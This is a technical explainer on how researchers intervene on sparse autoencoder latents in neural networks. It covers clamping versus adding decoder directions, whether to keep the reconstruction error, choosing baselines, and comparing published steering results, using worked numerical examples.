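# Implementation choices in interventions on sparse autoencoder latents

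## What does it mean to intervene on a sparse autoencoder latent?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each coordinate of this sparse description is called a latent, or a "feature" in many papers. Many latents are active mainly on one recognisable subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Intervening on a latent means changing its value while the language model is running and letting the model continue from the altered activation. Researchers do this to find out what the latent does or to steer the model's output.

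Carrying out the intervention requires several choices that this short description leaves open, and papers that describe their method in the same words sometimes differ in those choices.

### The vector that gets edited

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often preceded by a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. In one forward pass, the tokens go through a stack of layers, and the model produces probabilities for the next token at each position. To generate text, a program picks a token from these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

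Each token position in a transformer has a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so anything a researcher adds at one layer persists through the later layers unless one of them cancels it.

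Through attention, layers also move information between positions, but only forwards. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The vector at "bar" is the same in both sentences, because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. Likewise, an edit at the fourth token can change what the model computes at that token and later ones, but not at the first three.

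### What the autoencoder adds

Write h for the residual stream at one token and one layer. The SAE's encoder multiplies h by learned weights, adds an offset and sets weak results to zero. Out comes a long list of latent activations z₁, z₂, and so on, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns the list back into a vector. Each latent has a fixed decoder direction d, and the reconstruction is

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

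where b is a learned bias, the same for every token. Training rewards a close reconstruction and also rewards having few active latents. These two aims conflict, so the reconstruction is never perfect. What it misses is the error term, e = h − ĥ, and therefore

h = ĥ + e.

This holds exactly, for a bad SAE as much as for a good one, because e is by definition whatever is left over.

The error term can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the biggest with about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error term. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that the error term accounted for 1–15% of the variance for SAEs on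 Pythia-70M, a very small model. The error term also contains whatever the model represents that the SAE's dictionary lacks, so it is not just noise.

Marks and colleagues give every decoder direction length one, so changing a latent's activation by 2 moves h by a distance of 2.

In a made-up prompt of ten tokens, h has length 15 and the error e has length 5 at every token, so the squared length of e is 25/225, or about 11%, of the squared length of h. One latent, with unit decoder direction d, has activation 3 at token 4 and 0 at the other nine. At token 4 it contributes the vector 3d, which is a fifth as long as h and shorter than e.

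### From one procedure to a general formula

The usual point of reference for SAE interventions is the steering method of Templeton and colleagues. It goes as follows.

1. Run the model up to the layer where the SAE sits (in their case the middle layer) and take h.
2. Split h into the reconstruction ĥ and the error e.
3. Clamp one latent, meaning set it to a chosen value c whatever the encoder assigned. Leave all other latents alone and decode again.
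4. Add the old error back, unchanged, and continue the forward pass from the result.

The intervention was applied to every input at every token position. The value c may be negative, although the encoder never produces negative activations. If c is negative, the latent contributes a negative multiple of its direction.

Most of this machinery cancels. Moving one latent from z to c changes the reconstruction by (c − z)d and by nothing else, so the new activation is

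h′ = ĥ + (c − z)d + e = h + (c − z)d.

The intervention leaves the bias, the other latents and the error unchanged, so it is equivalent to adding one vector to h.

That is true of every intervention on a latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use it as their general definition: an intervention replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + edit,

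where the edit may depend on h and may differ from token to token. If an intervention changes several latents at once and keeps the error term, the edit is the sum of (new value − old value) × d over those latents. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, reach the same expression for models that control robots, by adding to h the difference between the decoded new code and the decoded old one.

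For the ten-token prompt, the common interventions come out like this when a researcher applies each of them at every token:

| Intervention | Edit at token 4 | Edit at each other token |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation (set the latent to 0) | −3d | none |
| Mean ablation (set it to a reference average r) | (r − 3)d | rd |
| Scaling (multiply it by a) | 3(a − 1)d | none |
| Clamping to c | (c − 3)d | cd |
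| Decoder addition (add α times the direction) | αd | αd |
| Zero ablation with the error term dropped | −3d − e | −e |

An edit can be larger than the activation it changes. Templeton and colleagues express c as a multiple of the latent's highest activation over the SAE's training data, and they typically tried values from −10 to 10. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. If the made-up latent's maximum is 3, a setting of 10 clamps it to 30. The edit then has length 27 at token 4 and length 30 at the other nine tokens, where the original activation has length 15.

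### Testing a latent and steering with it

Whether an edit of that size is reasonable depends on what it is for.

One purpose is to test what a latent does. Researchers usually find a latent by looking at which texts activate it, but this shows only a correlation. A latent could respond reliably to Turkish place names without affecting anything the model writes. Guo and colleagues give an example, which they picked for illustration after their main analysis. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at probability 0.349. They ranked the latents for this task by a statistical importance score computed from activations. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, with an edit only a quarter as long.

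Tan, He and colleagues (2026) saw a similar gap in *SAEScientist-Bench* when they asked AI agents to find the best latent for a given concept. The best agent's latents scored 92.91 out of 100 for separating texts about the concept from other texts, close to the 98.92 of latents chosen by experts. The best agent's latents scored 31.47 for how far adding the decoder direction brought the concept into the model's output, compared with 57.75 for the experts' latents.

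Tests of this kind often remove the latent. Marks and colleagues, for instance, define a latent's effect for a single input as the change in some measure of the output when the latent's activation is set to zero.

The other purpose is steering, where the output itself is the goal. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines it as influencing the output towards a concept while keeping the text coherent, ideally with a minimal change to the computation. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's release of SAEs for its own models, describes a model that kept switching into Chinese while answering an English prompt. Suppressing one strongly active Chinese-language latent stopped the switching.

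These purposes favour different settings. Someone testing what a latent does in ordinary text wants the edited activation to be one the model could plausibly have produced, because later layers may otherwise react in ways that never occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide variety of intervention methods often push activations outside the model's natural range. Someone steering can accept this as long as the text stays readable, and may have to. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp latents outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because they changed only one latent, whereas several related latents would be active together in real text. At around 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated over and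 over.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) measured how far apart the two regimes can be. The study used function vectors, which are steering directions built by averaging the outputs of attention heads, so its figures do not carry over directly to SAE latents. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in activation in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. They achieved 54% (Qwen) and 82% (Llama) of the effect of copying in the activations from a correct prompt at every remaining layer. Edits of natural size did almost nothing. The study covers only one task per model, but the failure of natural-sized edits is more telling because the tasks were chosen for how well steering worked on them.

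So successful steering is weak evidence about what a latent normally does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that steering shows a direction can be used to control the output, but that it takes further evidence to show the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept. Removing the latent where it is active is the more natural way to test a claim about its normal function. Steering strongly at every token suits someone who wants a different output.

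### The decisions that fix an edit

To reproduce an intervention, a reader needs to know seven things about it.

Code that writes the edited reconstruction back into the model without the error term e adds −e to the edit at every token, and how much damage this does varies from model to model. Decoder addition avoids this error because it never replaces h with a decoded vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses decoder directions this way for that reason.

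The researcher must also choose whether to set the latent, add to it or multiply it. Clamping a latent from z to c gives the same edit as adding α only where c − z = α. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) compares adding and multiplying as alternative methods on a speech-recognition model. If the operation sets the latent, the researcher must also choose the replacement value. Zero is the obvious choice for removal, and the main alternative is a reference average.

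An edit can also be conditional, most often applying only at tokens where the latent is already active. In the ten-token prompt, this condition would limit clamping to token 4.

Even unconditional interventions differ in which token positions they edit. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) edits only the last token of the prompt and no generated tokens. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) adds a decoder direction at every token during generation. Guo and colleagues ablate at every position except the first, while Jørgensen and Hansen edit every token, explicitly including BOS.

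The units of strength differ just as much, so "strength 2" means little unless the unit is given. Templeton and colleagues measure strength in multiples of a latent's maximum activation. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps latents to one or two times their mean activation on true-positive cases. Jørgensen and Hansen use the SAE's own scale and try values from 100 to 575.

The last choice is which layers to edit. An SAE is trained on activations from a particular layer, and the simplest intervention edits only that layer. *Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs for every layer of seven models, which makes it easy to edit several layers at once, but an edit at one layer changes the activations that the SAEs at later layers encode.

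Papers do not always state these choices, and citing a well-known method does not make them clear. Arad and colleagues describe their edit as similar to that of Templeton and colleagues, but their equation adds to the latent's existing activation instead of clamping it, measures the addition in multiples of the highest latent activation on the prompt, and sends the decoder's output back into the model with no error term. Jørgensen and Hansen cite the same precedent, and their equations do clamp the latent and restore the error. Both papers report scores for Gemma 2 9B models on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Both credit their gains over earlier SAE results to a better choice of latents, but comparing their scores also means comparing two different edits.

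## Should the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct be kept?

The shortest program for an SAE intervention encodes the activation h, changes one latent, decodes the new code and passes the result to the next layer. This loses the error term e, the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct, because the decoder's output doesn't include it. Keeping e requires adding it back to that output.

Write v for the latent's new value, whether that is zero, an average or a clamped value. The two versions then give different results:

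- error dropped: h′ = ĥ + (v − z)d = h + (v − z)d − e
- error kept: h′ = h + (v − z)d

If the error is kept, the bias and the other latents cancel because the decoder is linear apart from its bias. Two SAEs that agree on the latent's activation z and decoder direction d therefore make the same edit, even if one reconstructs much better than the other. Dropping the error also subtracts the reconstruction error e from the model's activation, even at tokens where the latent was inactive and an ablation should have done nothing.

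Jin and colleagues call the version that keeps the error a residual-preserving edit. They multiply the chosen latents by a factor α, which gives h + (α − 1)(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …), where the sum runs over those latents. With α = 1, this formula returns h exactly, while the version without the error returns ĥ.

Rescaling activations makes it easy to apply an edit of the wrong size. Templeton and colleagues, for example, multiply every activation by a constant before encoding it, so that the average squared length equals the number of dimensions. The cancellation still holds, but anyone who adds (v − z)d directly to the model's own h has to divide that term by the constant first.

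In the ten-token prompt, zero ablation with the error kept moves h by 3 at token 4 and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. If the error is dropped, h moves by 5, the length of e, at each of the other nine tokens, and by between 2 and 8 at token 4, depending on the angle between d and e. If d and e are perpendicular, the squared lengths of all ten changes add up to 259, of which the latent accounts for 9.

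Dropping the error matters less when the steering edit is strong. Clamping the same latent to 30 moves h by 27 or 30, depending on the token, and also dropping an error of length 5 makes that change only slightly longer. So dropping the error distorts ablations and other small edits the most.

### What it costs to run a model on reconstructions

A researcher can measure this damage by itself by replacing h with ĥ and making no other change. Jin and colleagues did this for OpenVLA and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) did it for CLIP, which matches images with text. The table shows some of their results. The score for the robot models is the share of simulated tasks completed, and the score for CLIP is a loss, where lower is better.

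| Where ĥ replaced h | Variance explained | Original model | Running on ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% success | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% success | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% success | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% success | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% success | 97.2% |
| CLIP, layer 1 MLP output | 81.7% | loss 3.41 | 4.52 |
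| CLIP, layer 3 MLP output | 77.7% | loss 3.42 | 3.50 |

OpenVLA completes no tasks when its SAE reconstructions miss a thousandth of the variance, while π0.5 works normally on reconstructions that miss forty times as much. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the way OpenVLA produces movements. It encodes each movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins, so a small error can lead to the wrong bin. The robot then acts on the wrong choice, and the mistakes compound from step to step. Failed runs typically ended with the robot almost motionless, and it stayed that way because its camera image no longer changed. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which tolerate small errors better.

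The damage seems to persist when the SAE is retrained. When Jin and colleagues retrained the layer-31 SAE from different random seeds and tested it on one group of tasks, OpenVLA completed 32% of them, compared with 76% for the original model.

Like OpenVLA, a language model chooses discrete tokens and then continues from its own choices. A loss measured on fixed text may therefore understate the effect of reconstructions on a long answer.

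Nor does variance explained predict the damage in CLIP. The layer-3 SAE reconstructs slightly worse than the layer-1 SAE but does less than a tenth of the harm. A popular summary score hides this difference. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, define "loss recovered" as

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the original model's loss, H* is the loss on reconstructions, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. The layer-1 SAE scores 91% and the layer-3 SAE 93%, which makes them look alike. The reason is that zeroing the layer-1 output is catastrophic, with a loss of 16.3, so a large absolute error still counts as a small share of the gap.

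The score can also mislead when the original and zeroed models have nearly the same loss. Joseph and colleagues report 100% recovery for a second family of SAEs that explain only 68–83% of the variance. In that test, the original model's loss was 6.762 and the zeroed model's was 6.908, the loss from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes, so there was almost nothing to recover. The raw change in loss or behaviour is a better guide for choosing between the two kinds of edit.

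More active latents help. At CLIP's layer 1, using an SAE with about 1,480 active latents per token instead of 250 lowered the loss from 4.52 to 3.48. But nearly 1,500 active latents per token is hardly sparse, and sparsity is the reason to use an SAE.

Averages over tokens hide other problems. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared SAE designs that matched on overall variance explained and found that the standard design failed on the tokens with the longest activation vectors. A few very large activations, the subject of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), can also dominate the variance, so an SAE can explain 99.9% of it and still reconstruct other activations poorly.

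### What is in the error?

Early evidence suggested that e is not random noise, which later layers might cope well without. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) report in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that Gurnee (2024) compared SAE errors with random perturbations of the same length and found that the SAE errors raised the model's loss more. Gurnee called these errors pathological.

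Two follow-up studies, one by Heimersheim and Mendel and one by Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random-direction baseline with the difference between two randomly chosen real activations. Against this new baseline, the SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful.

This is probably because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions mostly misses the directions the model uses, while the difference between two real activations does not. On this evidence, SAE errors have no special defect, but they are not harmless. Dropping e in the ten-token prompt is comparable to moving every token's activation a distance of 5 along the difference between two real activations.

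Engels and colleagues then examined the error itself, using published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 tokens to predict e from h, and tested it on about 97,000 others. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in e, depending on the SAE. A linear probe for the squared length of e explained 70–95% of the variance in that squared length. Some function of h must predict e, because e is a function of h by definition, but the fact that a linear map predicts much of it suggests that the SAE systematically misses whole groups of directions.

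This let Engels and colleagues split e into a linearly predictable part and a remainder, which they call nonlinear error. They trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well and found latents that were less interpretable, which suggests that most of the concepts a bigger dictionary could still learn are in the linear part. However, when they substituted reconstructions into the model, the two parts raised the loss equally for their size, so neither is safe to drop.

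Using a larger SAE removes only some of the error. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, with the number of active latents held fixed, a larger dictionary shrank the total error but left its nonlinear part roughly constant. Larger SAEs also failed on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The made-up prompt simplifies this by giving every token an error of length 5. In practice, dropping e affects some tokens far more than others.

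The error also depends on the SAE's training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained specifically on clinical text. Their error was smaller and more purely nonlinear than that of the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, which missed linear structure in clinical text that a dictionary could in principle have contained. When a general SAE is used on a specialised subject, more of that subject is therefore likely to end up in e.

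### Which run is the baseline?

An experiment without the error term can still be informative if it uses the right comparison. Let M(h) be some measure of the model's output when it continues from h, and let Δ = (v − z)d be the intended edit. Then

M(ĥ + Δ) − M(h) = [M(ĥ + Δ) − M(ĥ)] + [M(ĥ) − M(h)].

The first bracket is the latent's effect, and computing it requires a run on the unedited reconstruction. The second bracket is the effect of running the model on reconstructions, which does not depend on the edited latent. Comparing the edited run with the original model attributes both effects to the edit.

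Dropping the error can make a latent's effect look much larger than it is. Jin and colleagues zeroed latents one at a time at layer 31 of OpenVLA and kept the error. Zeroing the latents that their method ranked highest lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while zeroing randomly chosen latents left it at 68.7%. Without the error, the success rate would have been 34.8% before any latent was zeroed. Compared with the original 68.0%, zeroing a latent that does nothing would then have appeared to lower success by about 33 points, far more than the 19-point drop from zeroing the top-ranked latents.

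The correct baseline is not always enough. At OpenVLA's layers 0 and 16, the unedited reconstruction already gives 0% success, so no ablation could reduce success further. Even where success could still drop, the first bracket describes a latent's effect in a model already damaged by reconstruction error. Because later layers are nonlinear, removing a latent from ĥ can have a different effect from removing it from h.

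Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error sometimes makes little difference. In π0.5's action expert, the part of the model that generates movements, replacing activations with their reconstructions barely reduced success, but zeroing a single top-ranked latent with the error kept brought success to nearly zero at most layers. No plausible treatment of the error would change the conclusion that these latents matter. A reconstruction-only run takes little compute, so it makes sense to do one before deciding how to treat the error.

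### When the error hides the concept

Keeping the error also has a drawback, because the ablation won't fully remove a concept if e carries part of it.

Suppose later layers in the made-up model detect Turkish place names by measuring h along some direction u. At token 4 this measurement is 4, of which the latent supplies 2.4 and the error e supplies 1.6. Zeroing the latent and keeping e therefore leaves 40% of the signal. If the output hardly changes, the experimenter can conclude that this latent has little effect, but not that the model has no use for the concept.

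There are good reasons to think this happens in real models. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. What the model represents about the other boroughs must be spread over more general latents or remain in the error. They point out that the first is quite possible, because latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

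In a more direct comparison, Jin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether a robot would complete its task, using either OpenVLA's original activations or their SAE codes. Accuracy in the four groups of tasks ranged from 89% to 98% with the activations and from 79% to 93% with the codes, and it was lower with the codes in every group. This suggests that the codes lose some information relevant to success, but the gap may instead arise because classifiers are harder to train on codes of 32,768 numbers than on activations of 4,096.

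Some SAEs also leave part of a latent's own contribution in the error. Training often penalises the sum of the latent activations to make the code sparse, and Zhu and colleagues derive that this penalty amounts to subtracting a fixed quantity from every active latent. A latent that should be 3.5 might be 3, and the missing 0.5 stays in e along the same direction d. Setting the latent to zero removes 3 and leaves 0.5. SAEs that apply a hard threshold, such as the Gemma Scope SAEs, avoid this bias. Engels and colleagues found that such shrinkage did not explain why the errors they studied were so predictable.

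Dropping the whole error is a poor remedy. It removes the 1.6 that belongs to the concept, but also everything else in e, so a large effect proves little about Turkish place names. A narrower option is to remove the direction d from the full activation:

h′ = h − (d·h)d

where d·h is the component of h along d. Zhu and colleagues describe this operation, with an adjustable strength, under the name directional ablation. It removes whatever lies along d, whether the SAE attributed it to this latent, to other latents or to the error. It can therefore remove too much, because other latents often have directions that overlap with d. It can also remove too little, because the error may carry the concept along some other direction.

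Whether to keep the reconstruction error e depends on the claim. Keeping it gives the cleaner experiment for measuring the effect of one latent. But a claim that the model does not need a concept requires some evidence that e does not carry that concept.

### Giving the error its own node

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues treat the error as a possible part of a circuit, meaning a small set of internal components that together produce a behaviour. Their candidate components, or nodes, are the individual latents, plus one node for the error vector of each SAE at each token. They estimate the causal effect of an error node in the same way as the effect of a latent, and include any node whose effect is large enough.

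An error node is a dense vector, and nobody can say which text activates it, but the size of its effect shows how much of the behaviour the circuit's latents leave unexplained. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream error nodes badly disrupted the model, whereas removing those of the attention and MLP layers did less harm.

The same bookkeeping works for a single latent and takes four runs:

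| Activation passed on | What the run contains |
|---|---|
| h | the original model |
| h − zd | latent removed, error kept |
| h − e | error removed, latent kept |
| h − zd − e | both removed |

The third row is the unedited reconstruction, so it is also the baseline for the fourth. If the latent has a small effect when the error is present and a large one when it is absent, the latent and the error may carry the same information. That pattern is a reason to doubt a weak ablation result, but not proof, because running on ĥ can make the model more fragile in general.

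### What published methods do

Templeton and colleagues restore the error, Arad and colleagues leave it out, and several other papers do not make their choice clear.

*SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steering method as adding a scaled decoder direction to the "SAE outputs". Taken literally, that means ĥ + αd, so code written from this sentence would lose the reconstruction error. The equation right below it adds the direction to the original activation, which keeps the error. The paper's own method, which adds several directions at once, also starts from the original activation, so the wording is probably a slip.

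Joseph and colleagues include an error term when they define their SAEs, but they describe their interventions only as replacing a latent's activation with a chosen value or with zero. Their results weakly suggest that they kept the error. In the stricter version of a test on photographs of celebrities, zeroing randomly chosen latents left accuracy on the hardest group at its original 77.78% for every layer and every type of SAE they report. Discarding the error in each run would probably have changed that accuracy in at least one case, although classification accuracy can stay the same when the underlying activations change.

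The missing detail affects how to interpret a headline comparison by Zhu and colleagues. They tested whether steering does less damage to general ability with AbsTopK, their design that allows latents to take negative values. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the original model scored 52.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After steering, it scored 51.3 with AbsTopK, 49.1 with an ordinary TopK SAE and 48.8 with a JumpReLU SAE. Adding a vector built without any SAE directly to h gave 51.0.

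Zhu and colleagues define clamping as replacing one entry of the latent code, but do not say whether they add the reconstruction error back afterward. AbsTopK reconstructs activations more accurately than the other two designs in most of their tests. If they restored the error, reconstruction quality cannot explain AbsTopK's higher score, so the advantage must come from the latents or the strength of the edits. If they did not, some or all of its 2.2-point lead over TopK could come from adding a smaller −e at every token. An MMLU score for each SAE's unedited reconstruction would separate these explanations, but they do not report one.

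## Is clamping a latent the same as adding its decoder direction?

If the SAE's reconstruction error is kept, clamping a latent from z to c is the same as adding (c − z)d, where d is the latent's decoder direction. The coefficient c − z varies from token to token because z does. On tokens where the latent is inactive (z = 0), clamping it to c is the same as adding cd.

In the ten-token prompt, the latent has activation 3 at token 4 and 0 at the other nine tokens. The last two columns of the table give the latent's own contribution plus the edit, in multiples of d.

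| Operation | Edit at token 4 | Edit at each other token | Total at token 4 | Total elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 8 | 5d | 8d | 8 | 8 |
| Add 8d | 8d | 8d | 11 | 8 |
| Clamp to 2 | −d | 2d | 2 | 2 |
| Add 2d | 2d | 2d | 5 | 2 |
| Clamp to −4 | −7d | −4d | −4 | −4 |
| Add −4d | −4d | −4d | −1 | −4 |

At a strength of 8, clamping the latent and adding its decoder direction make the same edit at nine out of ten tokens. At a strength of 2, adding the direction strengthens the latent at token 4, the only token that expresses its concept, but clamping weakens it. With a negative target, clamping makes the larger edit at token 4 because it also cancels the latent's natural activation.

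### When the choice matters

If the addition's coefficient α equals c, the two edits differ by zd. This gap does not grow with c, so it matters less as steering gets stronger. If the latent stays within its recorded range, the gap is at most half the target when c is twice the latent's maximum activation, and at most a tenth when c is 10 times the maximum, the top of the range that Templeton and colleagues typically tried.

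Choosing a different coefficient for the addition can reduce the difference between the two edits. Over a set of tokens, the mean squared difference between α and c − z is smallest when α equals c minus the mean of z, and that minimum is the variance of z. For the ten tokens and a target of 8, the best α is 7.7, which leaves a root-mean-square difference of 0.9. If a latent had activation 3 at every token, there would be no difference, since clamping it to 8 would add 5d everywhere. The choice between clamping and adding therefore matters most for latents that are often active and at varying strengths. For a latent that is active at one token in ten thousand, the two edits are identical on most prompts.

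That reasoning assumes a fixed text, but a steered model generates its own. If the steering works, the text comes to mention the concept. The latent then activates on those mentions, and addition adds its constant vector to the contribution the latent already makes. The stronger effect may produce more mentions, which activate the latent again, and the model can end up repeating itself. Clamping holds the latent's contribution at c whatever the text contains. A run with clamping and a run with addition can therefore start with identical edits and diverge after the first mention of the concept, so a comparison on short answers may miss the difference.

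Even on a fixed text, clamping a latent to suppress it differs from adding a constant multiple of its decoder direction d. Adding −3d at every token cancels the latent at token 4 but changes the other nine tokens' coefficient on d to −3. Clamping the latent to 0 or scaling it changes only token 4, which no constant addition can do.

### Two operations called clamping

Some papers use the word for a different edit. Instead of the latent activation z, they set d·h, the projection of h onto d:

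h′ = h + (c − d·h)d

This version needs no encoder. The two numbers z and d·h usually differ, because the bias, the other latents and the error can all have components along d. Suppose d·h is 5 at token 4, where the latent supplies only 3, and −2 at token 7, where the latent is silent. A strength of 8 then gives three different edits:

| Operation | Token 4 (z = 3, d·h = 5) | Token 7 (z = 0, d·h = −2) |
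|---|---|---|
| Addition | 8d | 8d |
| Setting the latent | 5d | 8d |
| Setting the projection | 3d | 10d |

With a positive target, setting the latent never adds more of the decoder direction than addition does, because z is never negative in a standard SAE. Setting the projection can add more, as it does at token 7. With a target of 0, setting the latent is zero ablation, and setting the projection is the directional ablation that Zhu and colleagues describe.

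The difference between projection clamping and addition depends on how much of h lies along d. The component of h along a random direction in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n of the length of h. In a model with 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, which is negligible next to a steering edit half as long as h. But decoder directions are not random, and activations tend to share a large common component, so the actual fraction may be much higher. This fraction is easy to measure before choosing between the two methods.

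Citations do not reliably show which operation a paper used. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines clamping as setting the projection, but cites Templeton and colleagues, who set the latent instead, among its earlier users. It also describes a suppression method from other work as clamping values along a direction to zero, although that method's formula removes the projection only where it is positive. Reproducing a "clamping" result therefore requires the equation or the code.

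### Encoding the edited activation again

If a researcher clamps a latent to 8 and then runs the encoder on the edited activation h′, the encoder will usually return a value other than 8 for that latent.

For each latent, the encoder computes a score p = w·h + β, where w is the latent's encoder direction and β its offset, and sets weak scores to zero. The edit changes this score to

p′ = p + (c − z)(w·d).

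If the latent was active before the edit, then p = z in a standard ReLU encoder, and the new score equals c only when w·d = 1. Training does not normally enforce this, because the encoder and decoder have separate weights and training rewards reconstructing natural activations, not recovering edited codes.

If the latent's encoder direction w and decoder direction d have a dot product of 0.8, clamping the latent from 3 to 8 at token 4 gives a new encoder score of 3 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. At a token where the latent is inactive with a score of −2, the same clamp gives −2 + 8 × 0.8 = 4.4. Clamping it to 2 at that token gives −2 + 2 × 0.8 = −0.4, so the encoder still returns zero, as it did before the clamp. In a TopK SAE, the new score must also be among the k largest for the latent to be active.

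Other latents' scores change too, each by (c − z) times the overlap between its encoder direction and d. Some of this change is unavoidable when an SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions. For example, Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE latents, lists an SAE with 131,072 latents for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. If each edit changed its own latent's score by exactly the right amount and no others, the scores could change in 131,072 independent ways, but a 4,096-dimensional activation allows only 4,096.

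This does not mean the edit failed, because the language model does not run the SAE's encoder and its later layers receive exactly the intended change, (c − z)d. Comparing h′ − h with that vector is a better check of the code.

Re-encoding causes trouble if a program accidentally applies the same clamp twice, because the second pass reads 7 at token 4 and adds another d. Projection clamping avoids this problem. After the first pass d·h′ is exactly 8, so the second pass changes nothing.

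Making the encoder itself return 8 requires moving the activation by (8 − p)/(w·d) along d, provided that 8 is high enough to pass the encoder's threshold or ranking. The shift is 6.25d at token 4 and 12.5d at the silent token, compared with 5d and 8d for ordinary clamping. This is a different, stronger intervention, and it can disturb the other latents more.

### AxBench and the Eiffel Tower

Two experiments compared addition and clamping directly and reached opposite conclusions.

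The larger comparison is part of AxBench, the steering benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025. AxBench gives a model ordinary instructions while an intervention promotes an unrelated concept. A second language model gives each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. The SAE tests used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. AxBench's clamping, which follows Templeton and colleagues in setting the latent and adding back the SAE's reconstruction error, scored lower than addition.

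AxBench also includes a one-sided clamp, which raises the latent if it is below the target and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This clamp adds max(c − z, 0)d. In the ten-token prompt, a one-sided clamp to 2 would leave token 4 at 3 instead of lowering it. If the target is above the latent's highest natural value, the one-sided and ordinary clamps are the same.

The smaller experiment is *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025), an attempt to recreate Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude with an open model. Louapre searched Neuronpedia for latents about the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and chose the only clear one in layer 15, near the middle of the model's 32 layers. The latent's highest recorded activation was 4.77.

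Louapre first tuned the coefficient for simply adding the decoder direction, using 50 prompts and answers of up to 256 tokens. Coefficients below 5 had almost no effect. Between 5 and 10, the Eiffel Tower began to appear in the answers, while fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. Higher values produced strings of the letter E. The best coefficient was 8.5, a little over half the typical length of the activation at that layer and 1.8 times the latent's recorded maximum.

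Louapre then clamped the same latent at the same strength of 8.5 and tested the intervention on the 400 prompts used to evaluate addition, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Clamping raised concept inclusion, both in the judge's grades and in a count of answers containing "eiffel", and did not harm fluency or instruction following. The article shows the size of the gain only in bar charts.

| | AxBench | *The Eiffel Tower Llama* |
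|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Concepts | 500 in the main set | 1 |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | GPT-OSS |
| Strength | selected for each concept | 8.5, tuned for addition |
| Overall score, addition | about 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Overall score, prompting | about 0.9 | 1.67 |
| Clamping compared with addition | lower overall score | more concept inclusion, no harm to the other grades |

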